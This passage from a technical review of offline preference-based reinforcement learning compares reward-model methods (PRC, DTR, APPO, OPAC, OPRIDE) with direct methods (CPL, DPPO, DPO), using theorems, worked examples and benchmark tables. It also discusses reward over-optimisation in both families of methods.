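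Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, apply contrastive preference learning to recordings that already show which attempts succeeded, so no annotator is needed. Successful runs serve as the preferred segments and failed runs as the rejected ones. The method also generates synthetic behaviour outside the recorded data and treats it as additional failures.

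This addresses the three-action problem more directly than $\lambda$ does, because a synthetic failure gives an unrecorded action a low rank, while $\lambda$ only rewards the policy for staying near recorded actions. Qiu and colleagues report much better final performance and faster learning than existing offline methods on sparse-reward benchmarks. The approach assumes that unrecorded behaviour is bad, so it could also teach the policy to avoid a good action that nobody recorded.

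## Two-stage methods that limit reward errors

A two-stage method can use a reward model and still treat unrecorded behaviour cautiously. Several such methods assume that the learned rewards will contain errors and are designed to keep the second stage from magnifying them.

### Forbidding unsupported actions

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRC, which clones the recorded behaviour and then lets the second stage change each torque only within a fixed distance of the cloned action. This is meant to stop the policy from seeking out actions whose rewards are overestimated. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the clone, but a large enough reward error can outweigh it. PRC's limit holds however large the error is. Over nine D4RL datasets, PRC averaged 74.4, against 65.3 for IQL with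 the same reward model and 58.9 for the penalty. The comparison favours PRC, however, because its second stage trained in the simulator and IQL did not, so the method as tested is not strictly offline. Xu and colleagues also used a million scripted labels and reported the best policy seen during training.

### DTR: tying the critic to whole recordings

Even if every action is close to a recorded one, a critic can join pieces of different recordings into a route that it overvalues because of a reward error. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* with a small task in which the reward model gives one step a reward of 3 instead of 2. The other numbers here are only for illustration. One recording goes from A through B to the goal and earns 3.5. Another goes from A to C, earning 1, and then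 ends badly. A third starts elsewhere and goes from C to the goal, a step that earns 2 but that the reward model scores as 3. The route from A through C to the goal is therefore worth 3, but the critic values it at 4 and prefers it to the route through B.

A Decision Transformer would not make this mistake, because no recording that starts at A takes that route. Asked for a high return from A, it copies the route through B. It would also miss the joined route if that route really were better. DTR combines the two approaches, starting with imitation and gradually giving the critic more influence. At update $k$ of $K$, the policy minimises

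$$L_\pi=L_{\text{DT}}-\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\Big],\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{k}{K}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\max}}{\mathbb{E}|Q|}.$$

$L_{\text{DT}}$ is the squared error in reproducing the recorded actions and states, given the return-to-go computed from the learned rewards. $\hat a_i$ is the policy's own action. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ makes the balance independent of the reward scale, which the labels don't determine.

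The critic also stays close to the recordings. In a stretch of up to 20 recorded steps ending at step $t$, its target for a step $n$ places before the end is

$$\hat r_{t-n}+\gamma\,\hat r_{t-n+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{t-1}+\gamma^{n}\min\{Q_1(s_t,\hat a_t),\,Q_2(s_t,\hat a_t)\}.$$

It adds up the learned rewards along the recording and estimates value only at the end, using the lower of two critics' estimates. This leaves fewer places where the critic can switch to another recording, but it doesn't correct errors in the learned rewards for the recorded steps.

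DTR uses *ensemble normalisation* to reduce those errors. Tu and colleagues found that the reward model gave quite different states nearly the same reward. Rescaling the rewards makes the differences clearer but also magnifies the errors. DTR therefore trains three reward networks, rescales each one's output separately and averages the results, so their errors partly cancel where the networks disagree.

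DTR has no rewards to subtract from the target return at test time, so it lowers the target by a fixed amount at each step. It tries five starting targets, from half to twice the best return in the data, and takes the action with the highest critic value.

The main experiment used 2,000 human labels per dataset, collected by crowdsourcing. The table averages the hopper, walker and half-cheetah scores. The "fixed weight" column shows an existing method that combines a transformer with a critic but doesn't change the balance between the two during training.

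| Datasets | Reward model and IQL | DPPO | Decision Transformer, learned reward | Transformer and critic, fixed weight | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 57.5 | 37.0 | 54.6 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Medium-replay | 64.1 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Medium-expert | 98.2 | 102.8 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 103.7 |
| Average | 73.3 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

DTR's 18-point lead over DPPO is not a fair comparison of the two approaches. Tu and colleagues took DPPO's medium-replay and medium-expert scores from An and colleagues, who used at most 500 labels per dataset. For the medium datasets, Tu and colleagues ran DPPO themselves, and it scored 28.4 on the walker. Plain cloning scored 73.5 on the same recordings in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the settings for that DPPO run were probably poor.

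The comparison with IQL is more useful. DTR led by 9.6 points, and the fixed-weight method already had about half of that lead. That method averaged 78.3, which rose to 80.3 with only the growing weight added, 79.6 with only the normalisation, and 82.9 with both. On three robot-hand tasks, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL 38.1, although the plain Decision Transformer did better than DTR at turning a pen.

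These gains may not all come from preventing false joins. DTR averaged 87.5 on the six medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, while IQL with the *true* reward averaged 82.7 on the same datasets in An and colleagues' experiments, so DTR may simply be a stronger offline algorithm. Running both algorithms with true and learned rewards would show whether DTR's lead grows when the rewards contain errors. The DTR paper's theorem doesn't explain the gains either, because it assumes a pessimistic choice of reward, which DTR doesn't use.

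### Planning for the worst plausible reward

That pessimistic choice comes from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many reward functions fit a small set of labels almost equally well. Instead of trusting the best-fitting one, they keep the whole set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ of reward functions whose loss is close to the lowest, and judge each policy by the least favourable member. As *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* presents it, the rule is

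$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\big(V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the recordings. The rule compares $\pi$ with $\mu$ because preference labels reveal only differences between trajectories.

In the earlier crouch example, every 100-step segment contained one crouch, so the labels were consistent with crouching being worth either 0 or 1. Both versions of the reward are in $\hat{\mathcal R}$. Taking the minimum means evaluating a policy that crouches forever with the version that gives it no reward, so the policy no longer looks attractive.

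The guarantee takes only a few lines. Write $G_r(\pi)=V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r$ and suppose the true reward $r^*$ is in the set. The true reward can't be less favourable than the least favourable one, and $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case, so

$$G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}G_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}G_r(\pi^*).$$

Subtracting both ends from $G_{r^*}(\pi^*)$ gives

$$V^{\pi^*}_{r^*}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^*}\;\le\;\max_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\big[G_{r^*}(\pi^*)-G_r(\pi^*)\big].$$

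The right side depends on how much the plausible rewards disagree about the best policy, compared with the recorded behaviour, so the data doesn't have to cover every bad policy that a reward error might make attractive. However, the answer is hard to compute. When the environment is unknown, the full method also takes the worst case over a set of environment models, so it has to solve three nested optimisation problems. Nobody has a practical way to do this with neural networks.

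### APPO: the same idea as a game

APPO (adversarial preference-based policy optimisation) replaces the set with a penalty. After fitting an ordinary reward model $\hat r$, Kang and Oh set up a game. One player picks the policy. The other picks a reward that makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the recordings, and pays for departing from $\hat r$:

$$\min_r\;V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r),\qquad \mathcal E(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|.$$

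Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The penalty compares differences between totals because the labels contain information only about these differences. Suppose $\hat r$ gives the crouch a reward of 1. Lowering it to 0 takes 1 off both totals in every recorded pair, so the penalty stays at zero. Over 100 steps, the change lowers the return of a policy that always crouches by 100 and the return of the recorded behaviour by 1. The second player gains 99 without increasing the penalty, and the first has to find another policy. The same change gains nothing against a policy that crouches as rarely as the recorded hopper.

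Played literally, the game would require running each new policy in the environment and training a new critic for each new reward. APPO avoids both. First, a standard identity expresses the difference in value through the recorded states:

$$V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[Q^\pi_r(s,\pi(s))-Q^\pi_r(s,a)\big].$$

Second, every Q-function implies a reward, the fact on which IPL depends. The second player can therefore choose $Q$ directly:

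$$\min_Q\;\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r_Q).$$

The first term lowers the value of the policy's actions and raises the value of the recorded ones. The second keeps the implied segment totals close to those of the reward model. PVO later dropped the first term and used a squared version of the second. In the theoretical algorithm, each round multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

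This makes the problem one of ordinary gradient training, and APPO still has a guarantee. Leaving out constants and a usually smaller term for the environment model, the shortfall is at most about

$$C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H L_R}{M}}\;+\;R_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{H\,T\,L_F}{N}}\;+\;R_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}$$

after $T$ rounds with $M$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled pairs. $L_R$ and $L_F$ are logarithmic terms for the flexibility of the reward model and critic, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. More rounds shrink the last term but enlarge the middle one, because the data has to support a reliable critic for every round's policy. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many labels and rounds, and 16 times as many unlabelled pairs. Zhan and colleagues' method would need only four times as many, if anyone could run it.

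The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio, over all complete trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under the best policy to its probability under the recorded policy. If the recorded policy takes the best action 90% of the time in a predictable environment, it completes a perfect 100-step run about once in 38,000 attempts, so $C$ is about 38,000. The required number of labels grows with the square of $C$. The theorem gives a reason for the design, but users can't rely on it to decide how many labels to collect. The experiments also use a version of the method without the environment model or the mixture of policies.

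Kang and Oh tested APPO on the eight MetaWorld tasks from *Listwise Reward Estimation*, using five seeds and data recorded during online agents' training runs. The table gives average success rates in percent. Kang and Oh ran APPO and the plain reward model with IQL themselves, using the same reward-model design, and copied the results in the other columns from the earlier paper.

| Scripted labels | IQL, true reward | Reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer and IQL | DPPO | IPL | APPO |
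|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 86.1 | 50.8 | 38.7 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 56.1 |

APPO and the plain reward model both far outperform the direct methods. APPO leads the plain model by about five points on average, but each did better than the other in eight of the 16 combinations of task and label count. The gaps on individual tasks can be much larger. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts at reaching past a wall to press a button, compared with 0.3% for the plain model. On a sweeping task with the same number of labels, APPO succeeded in 27% of attempts and the plain model in 87%. APPO's success rate on the sweeping task fell to 17% with 1,000 labels.

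On the wall task, APPO also beat IQL with the true reward, which reached 56%. Some of its advantage must therefore come from a critic that suits the task better, not from protection against reward errors. Pessimism may explain the poor result on the sweeping task, if the adversarial term lowers the value of actions that were in fact good. In PVO's later experiments on the same recordings, the plain reward model with IQL averaged 56% and APPO 55% over both label counts. Reimplementing the baseline can change its score enough to account for a five-point lead.

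### Doubting the dynamics as well

APPO's theorem requires a family of critics flexible enough to include the true Q-function of every policy. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) removes this requirement by planning with a learned model of the environment. In its game, the second player chooses both the reward and the dynamics, and is penalized separately for departing from the best-fitting version of each. The method therefore addresses gaps in the recordings as well as errors in the rewards. The data it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for APPO. But the bound contains a factor for how badly the environment model predicts the states visited by the policies that arise during training. If one of those policies visits states far from those in the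 recordings, this factor can be large even when the data covers the best policy well. Wang and Zhou report results competitive with the leading offline methods on eight MetaWorld tasks with human labels.

### Choosing better comparisons

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to need fewer labels by choosing which comparisons to request. It trains several reward models, each with its own value function, and asks the annotator to compare the two recorded segments whose estimated difference in value varies most across the models. Disagreement about rewards is a worse guide, because two actions that both lead to a dead end may have very uncertain rewards, and no good policy would take either. With ten scripted labels per task, choosing by value gave a normalised score of 79 on a peg-insertion task, while choosing by reward gave 10. OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor, typically to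 0.7 or 0.8, on the recorded steps where the value estimates vary most. With non-negative rewards, this reduces the value of doubtful steps and carries less of any later error back to them. Over ten MetaWorld tasks, OPRIDE averaged 67 and Preference Transformer 31. (The paper prints 65.3 for OPRIDE, but its ten results average 67.3.) On a pushing task, however, OPRIDE scored 59 and a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, so the labels contributed little. Preference Transformer scored 17 on that task, so a bad reward model can be worse than none. OPRIDE also needs an annotator who can answer between rounds of training, so it can't start from a finished set of labels.

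### What the repairs cost

On one graphics card, DTR took about ten hours per locomotion task, compared with five for a reward model with IQL. Training the reward model took two minutes. The second stage uses almost all the computation, so leaving out only the reward model would save very little. CPL saves computation because it also leaves out the critic.

APPO takes less computation, running 250,000 updates on MetaWorld in three to four hours. Wang and Zhou's method must train a dynamics model and then, in every round, search again for the worst reward and dynamics. OPRIDE retrains its reward and value functions after each answer, but its reward networks share all their layers except the last. Increasing the number of reward networks from two to ten therefore raised the total time only from about 1.1 to 1.3 hours.

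Tuning may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, since it is hard without a simulator. Tu and colleagues set DTR's $\eta_{\max}$ separately for each task, from 0.001 for opening a door to 3 for hopper medium-replay. They also shortened the stretches of recording from 20 steps to 5 on two half-cheetah datasets. APPO learned successfully with a wide range of $\lambda$ values, but Kang and Oh also cut the policy's learning rate to a tenth of IQL's and updated the critic's target network more slowly to keep training stable.

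### What an explicit reward model is good for

Apart from any effect on benchmark scores, a reward model is also useful for inspection. Tu and colleagues plotted the rewards for a hopper that jumps for 712 steps and then falls. A step-by-step model's rewards followed the jumps, the landings and the fall. Preference Transformer's rewards hardly changed with these events and, for the first 600 steps, repeated a pattern every 200 steps. The repetition probably arose because the network had learned from 200-step segments, so the researchers had cut longer runs into pieces of that length. Kim and colleagues' own procedure, which always feeds in the most recent steps, should avoid this. With a policy from CPL, a developer can look up the probability of each action, but can't tell from a low probability whether the action is bad in itself or leads somewhere bad.

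Inspection can't catch everything. A plot of the wrongly rewarded crouch would look odd only to someone who already suspected that crouching was worthless.

A learned reward can also be used to train a different policy. Xu and colleagues describe it as a compact and transferable definition of the task, and point out that each stage can use any existing algorithm. Transfer is most useful when the environment changes. If the floor becomes slippery, a reward for moving forward and landing steadily still describes what the annotator wanted, but a CPL policy's log-probabilities do not, because they also encode which actions worked on the old floor. New training can start from the old reward model, provided the new states resemble those in the labelled segments. IPL's implicit reward could in principle serve the same purpose.

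A reward model can also label any amount of new data. When Tu and colleagues trained DTR on the labelled segments alone, its average fell from 82.9 to 73.4, and its score on hopper medium-replay fell from 92.5 to 49.0. The lost reward labels may not explain the whole drop, because cutting the data into 200-step segments also hides how each recording ended. DPPO's preference predictor can also label unlimited pairs of segments, but its labels indicate only which of two segments is better, and a critic needs a reward for each step to carry value from one recording to another.

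## When theory favours a reward model and when it favours direct learning

The experiments so far compare methods that differ in several ways at once. A theorem can isolate the effect of the reward model by holding everything else equal. Most of the relevant theorems were written for language models, where the two-stage method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO is the standard direct method. These theorems often treat a whole response as one action, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a hopper that takes 1,000 steps.

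### When both methods give the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods agree if the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that fits the labels best when the score of a trajectory is its summed log-probability. The best-fitting reward is then $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$. The second stage looks for the policy with the highest total reward plus a bonus for variety, and for any policy $\pi$ that objective is

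$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=-\text{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\hat\pi})\;\le\;0.$$

$P_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories under $\pi$, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the second stage returns $\hat\pi$, the policy the direct method found. With a reference policy, as in DPO, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the best policy overall.

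The result holds for any set of labels, however small, so a shortage of labels doesn't by itself favour either method. A shortage matters when the two networks can represent different functions, or when training is more likely to find some of the functions that fit the labels than others. Swamy and colleagues add that a reward model can't contain more information about the annotator than its labels do, so any advantage it has must come from something other than extra information.

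Two conditions fail for the hopper. The first is that the second stage must be exact. This is plausible for a language model, whose environment only appends the chosen word to the text, but an offline algorithm has to infer the hopper's dynamics from recordings. The second condition is that labels must compare complete runs, whereas robot labels usually compare segments. Summed rewards, unlike summed advantages, don't account for the state where a segment ends, so a reward model and a policy can predict different labels even when they imply the same behaviour.

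### Counting parameters

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward and policy classes differ in size. In its main setting, the agent sees a state, takes one action and stops. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features. The policy is *log-linear*, meaning that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. Both methods maximise $\mathbb{E}[r]-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a reference policy and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

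With $n$ labels, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most about

$$\underbrace{\alpha K+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}}_{\text{two-stage}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\alpha K+\frac{d_P}{\alpha n}}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and coverage factors. The coverage factors grow when the labelled pairs hardly differ in some feature. The proof for the two-stage method splits the loss into the same three differences as the proof of the $2e/(1-\gamma)$ bound.

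Someone using the two-stage method can fit the reward first and then set the temperature $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the first term. This doesn't work for DPO, because $\alpha$ also divides its second term. With $K=1$, the best $\alpha$ for DPO is $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes both terms equal to that value.

For example, a reward might have 10 features, such as forward speed and tilt, while the policy has 1,000 features. The table shows the second term of each bound for this example.

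| Labels | Two-stage | DPO, $\alpha=1$ | DPO, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

With 500 labels, the number in the hopper medium-replay dataset, DPO's bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. At its best temperature, DPO needs 100 times as many labels as the two-stage method to reach the same bound, because its policy has 100 times as many parameters.

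At $\alpha=1$, DPO appears to overtake the two-stage method after 100,000 labels, but this crossover is probably an artefact of the analysis, although Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO overtakes it for large samples. At a fixed temperature, the two-stage policy's loss in the regularised objective is $\alpha$ times its KL divergence from the best regularised policy. For small reward errors, this is roughly the variance of the error divided by $2\alpha$, and the variance shrinks like $d_R/n$. The two-stage loss should then shrink like $d_R/(\alpha n)$, the same rate as DPO's but with the smaller dimension. If both methods use the same features and temperature, they return the same policy by the equivalence result, so neither can overtake the other. The column for $\alpha=1$ also omits the term $\alpha K$, which is 1 here, the whole range of the reward.

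DPO has a clearer advantage when no weighted sum of the reward features equals the true reward. If the best available sum is off by up to $\epsilon$, the two-stage bound gains a term $2\epsilon$ that more labels can't remove. DPO's extra term is the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a multiple of the temperature $\alpha$, so it shrinks to zero if the temperature is lowered as labels accumulate. If $\epsilon=0.05$ and every divergence equals 1, the two-stage bound is about 0.13 and DPO's about 0.73 with 10,000 labels. With a million labels, they are about 0.10 and 0.09. Nika and colleagues have to assume that the divergence between the best regularised policy and its closest log-linear fit stays bounded. Lowering the temperature makes the best policy more extreme, so this divergence may grow without bound.

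In a one-step problem, the 990 extra features add little to the policy, since the reward's own features are enough to write down the best regularised policy. Over many steps they matter, because the right torque depends on what happens later. Nika and colleagues extend the comparison to Markov decision processes with predictable transitions and labels on whole trajectories. They replace the policy with its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action, and assume it is also log-linear. The bounds keep their form, with the number of occupancy features in place of $d_P$.

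This result supports the two-stage method for long tasks with simple rewards, but it doesn't describe the algorithms used on robots. CPL and DPPO train action probabilities, not occupancy measures, which have to be consistent with the environment's dynamics. The theorem also assumes that the second stage finds its optimum exactly, so it leaves out the errors a critic adds when it learns from incomplete recordings.

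### Which network falls short

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead removes sampling error by giving both methods unlimited labels. It also assumes perfect optimisation, and examines what happens when a network can't represent its target.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Same result | DPO at least as good |
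| Policy class does not | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win; same result if the classes match |

The bottom-left case is the least obvious, so a small example may help. Three states occur equally often, and the policy is limited to using the same probabilities in all of them. Going left is better by 10 in the first state, and going right is better by 2 in each of the other two. On average, left is better by 2, so with $\alpha=1$ and a uniform reference the two-stage method goes left 88% of the time. DPO instead fits the labels. Annotators choose left almost always in the first state and 12% of the time in each of the others, so the DPO policy goes left 41% of the time, the average of the three. Because a label records only which action was preferred, the much larger difference in the first state has little extra effect on the labels. A reward model with separate values for the three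 states can recover the size of each difference, and the second stage then takes those sizes into account.

Shi and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave the two-stage method the true reward, it beat online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of its own outputs. With a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy, DPO did better. When both the policy and the reward model were restricted, the two-stage method did worse, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. These experiments confirm that each case can occur, but a robotics team can't use them to determine which case it is in. IQL also differs from the theorem's second stage, which finds the best policy in the class for the learned reward.

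### Why a reward can be easier to learn than its policy

Even when both networks are large enough, their targets may not be equally hard to learn. The log-probability of an action in the best policy depends on its Q-value, and therefore on everything that follows. For example, a reward for forward speed may depend on only one or two of the hopper's measurements, while the log-probability of a torque has to reflect whether the hopper will land upright half a second later.

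Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that writes two words. The reward of the first word depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the best policy's log-probability for that word also depends on the value of the possible second words, which generally involves all $d$ features. With $n$ labels, the squared error of the learned reward falls like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's falls like $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, the reward model's rate is about 14 times smaller.

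However, this estimator has to search over about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of 10 features. For a practical estimator, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and for such large samples $d/n$ is *smaller* than the practical estimator's bound. The theorem therefore separates DPO only from an ideal reward learner that nobody can run at this scale. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when labels were few, so the effect may be real even if the theorem doesn't explain it.

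Swamy and colleagues reach a similar view from experiments on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same starting network on the same human labels. They generated 25 summaries per post, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. This extra round used the same training settings and no new human labels, yet GPT-4o judged its summaries to be better. The lead over offline DPO stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the number of labels.

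Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, so more generated data was not enough to explain the two-stage method's lead. Training on a narrower set of summaries did not remove the lead either. The remaining explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. If training favours simple reward functions, the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches through all policies.

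If the idea is right, the lead should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the extra round gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, because a checker would need to memorise the reference and could then copy it out. The ROUGE-L test is more convincing because two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In that test, another epoch of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached its ceiling.

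Swamy and colleagues give a maze example in a footnote that applies better to long trajectories. A few comparisons can teach a reward model that reaching the goal is good and walking through walls is bad, whereas a policy needs to learn the right direction in every cell. They predict that the two-stage method's advantage grows as tasks require more planning, but their experiments don't test this.

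Unlike the summarisation model, which could write new text for the reward model to judge, an offline robot can't try new movements. But it has plenty of unlabelled recordings. Once the reward model has identified the goal, a critic can use these recordings to learn how to reach it, which CPL can't do. The generation–verification argument therefore favours a reward model most when labels are scarce and the recordings cover the task well. Without good recordings, the second stage has no reliable way to learn how to reach the goal, even when the goal is simple and the reward model has identified it.

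### Must the errors cascade?

A preference label on a whole trajectory doesn't identify the reward of any single step, and the earlier examples showed how a policy can exploit this ambiguity. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the ambiguity does limited harm when the recordings cover the right states and actions.

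Their algorithm, OPAC, keeps a reward model but refits it together with the critic in every round. For the current policy $\pi$, it chooses a reward $r$ and a critic $f$ that minimise

$$\sum_h\mathbb{E}_D\big[f(s_h,\pi)-f(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{Bellman}}(r,f)+\lambda\,L_{\text{pref}}(r).$$

Here $f(s_h,\pi)$ is the critic's average value for the policy's actions. The first term makes the critic rate the policy as low as possible relative to the recordings, the second makes the critic consistent with the reward, and the third is the usual preference loss. The policy then shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values. This resembles APPO, except that APPO requires its second player to be consistent with a reward model fitted in advance. By this report's definitions, OPAC is a single-phase method with a reward model.

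The main tool comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, who found that learning from trajectory totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the length of the run. In the sharper form that Ren and Xie use, any error $g(s,a)$ satisfies

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\;\le\;H\,C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

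$H$ is the length of a run, $\mu$ is the recorded policy, and $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ take an action in a state at a given step. A small error in recorded totals therefore limits the error in a new policy's total, even if single steps remain ambiguous.

The error in the crouch's reward stayed hidden because every 100-step recording contained exactly one crouch. If the recorded hopper always leaves the crouch at once, the recordings never show it staying there, so $C$ is infinite for a policy that stays. If the hopper crouches with a 1% chance at every step, $C$ is 100, but some recordings contain no crouch and others two or three, so comparing them can expose the error. Once the average error is subtracted, the errors in the recorded totals have a variance of 0.99. By the inequality, the error for the policy that always crouches is then at most $\sqrt{100\times100\times0.99}\approx99.5$,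 and the actual error is 99. The reward model can still be badly wrong, but reducing its error on recorded totals now lowers this limit.

When the function classes are adequate and OPAC runs for enough rounds, its shortfall with $n$ labelled pairs is at most about

$$c_1H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}+c_2\sqrt{\frac{H\,C(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how much the comparisons reveal about differences in return. Because of the pessimism in the first term of the objective, only the best policy $\pi^*$ has to be covered, as in ordinary offline learning with known rewards.

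APPO's ratio over complete trajectories is about 38,000 when the recorded policy takes the best action 90% of the time. In the same example, Ren and Xie's ratio is 1.1 if the robot returns to the best path after each mistake. If every mistake takes the robot off that path permanently, their ratio is also 38,000, so the reduction depends on whether the recordings include recoveries.

The assumptions are demanding. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model on the total rewards of complete runs, and the reward class must contain the true reward. For every candidate reward and policy, the critic class must also contain the result of a Bellman update, and the minimisation must be exact. Even if all of this holds, coming within 10% of the highest possible return over 100 steps takes about 1.1 million labelled pairs, ignoring $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the formula is not suitable for planning a project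 with 500 pairs.

The theorem for OPAC weakens the claim that a reward model makes a harmful cascade of errors unavoidable. Errors still pass from the reward model to the critic and the policy, but in OPAC they grow polynomially with trajectory length and shrink with more preference labels. The theorem doesn't extend to IQL trained on a frozen reward model, which lacks OPAC's pessimism about rewards.

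Part of the data requirement also comes from the feedback rather than the reward model. Ren and Xie prove that when each trajectory comes with one noisy total instead of a reward for every step, any algorithm may need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hard case has predictable transitions, two actions and good coverage, so the extra factor of $H$ comes from compressing many rewards into one number. The same limit applies to a direct method that learns from such totals. The proof covers numerical totals, not preferences, but a comparison between two trajectories seems unlikely to be more informative than both of their totals.

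The form of the goal matters even more. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, as in an assembly job that one mistake ruins, any offline learner, with or without a reward model, may need twice as many trajectories for each added step. For 20 steps, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate can take more than 260,000 trajectories with success labels.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

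One argument for direct methods is that they train no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such exploitation in the two-stage method. They used one reward model in place of human annotators and trained a second on its labels. Optimising a language model too hard for the second model's scores could lower its score under the first.

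Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern without a separate reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, each at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As a model moved further from its reference, its win rate first rose and then fell. When the constraint was loose, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and models trained with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, deteriorated least.

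Gao and colleagues modelled quality under the two-stage method as $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The same form fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match is weak evidence that both methods fail for the same reason.

The causes may well differ. Two-stage training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. A direct loss never evaluates unlabelled responses, and many policies that favour them fit the labels equally well, as the three-action example for CPL showed. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this in a small decision tree with three actions at each state and a single labelled pair of trajectories. During training, both the preferred and the rejected trajectory became less likely, and some trajectories that were not in the data gained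 substantial probability.

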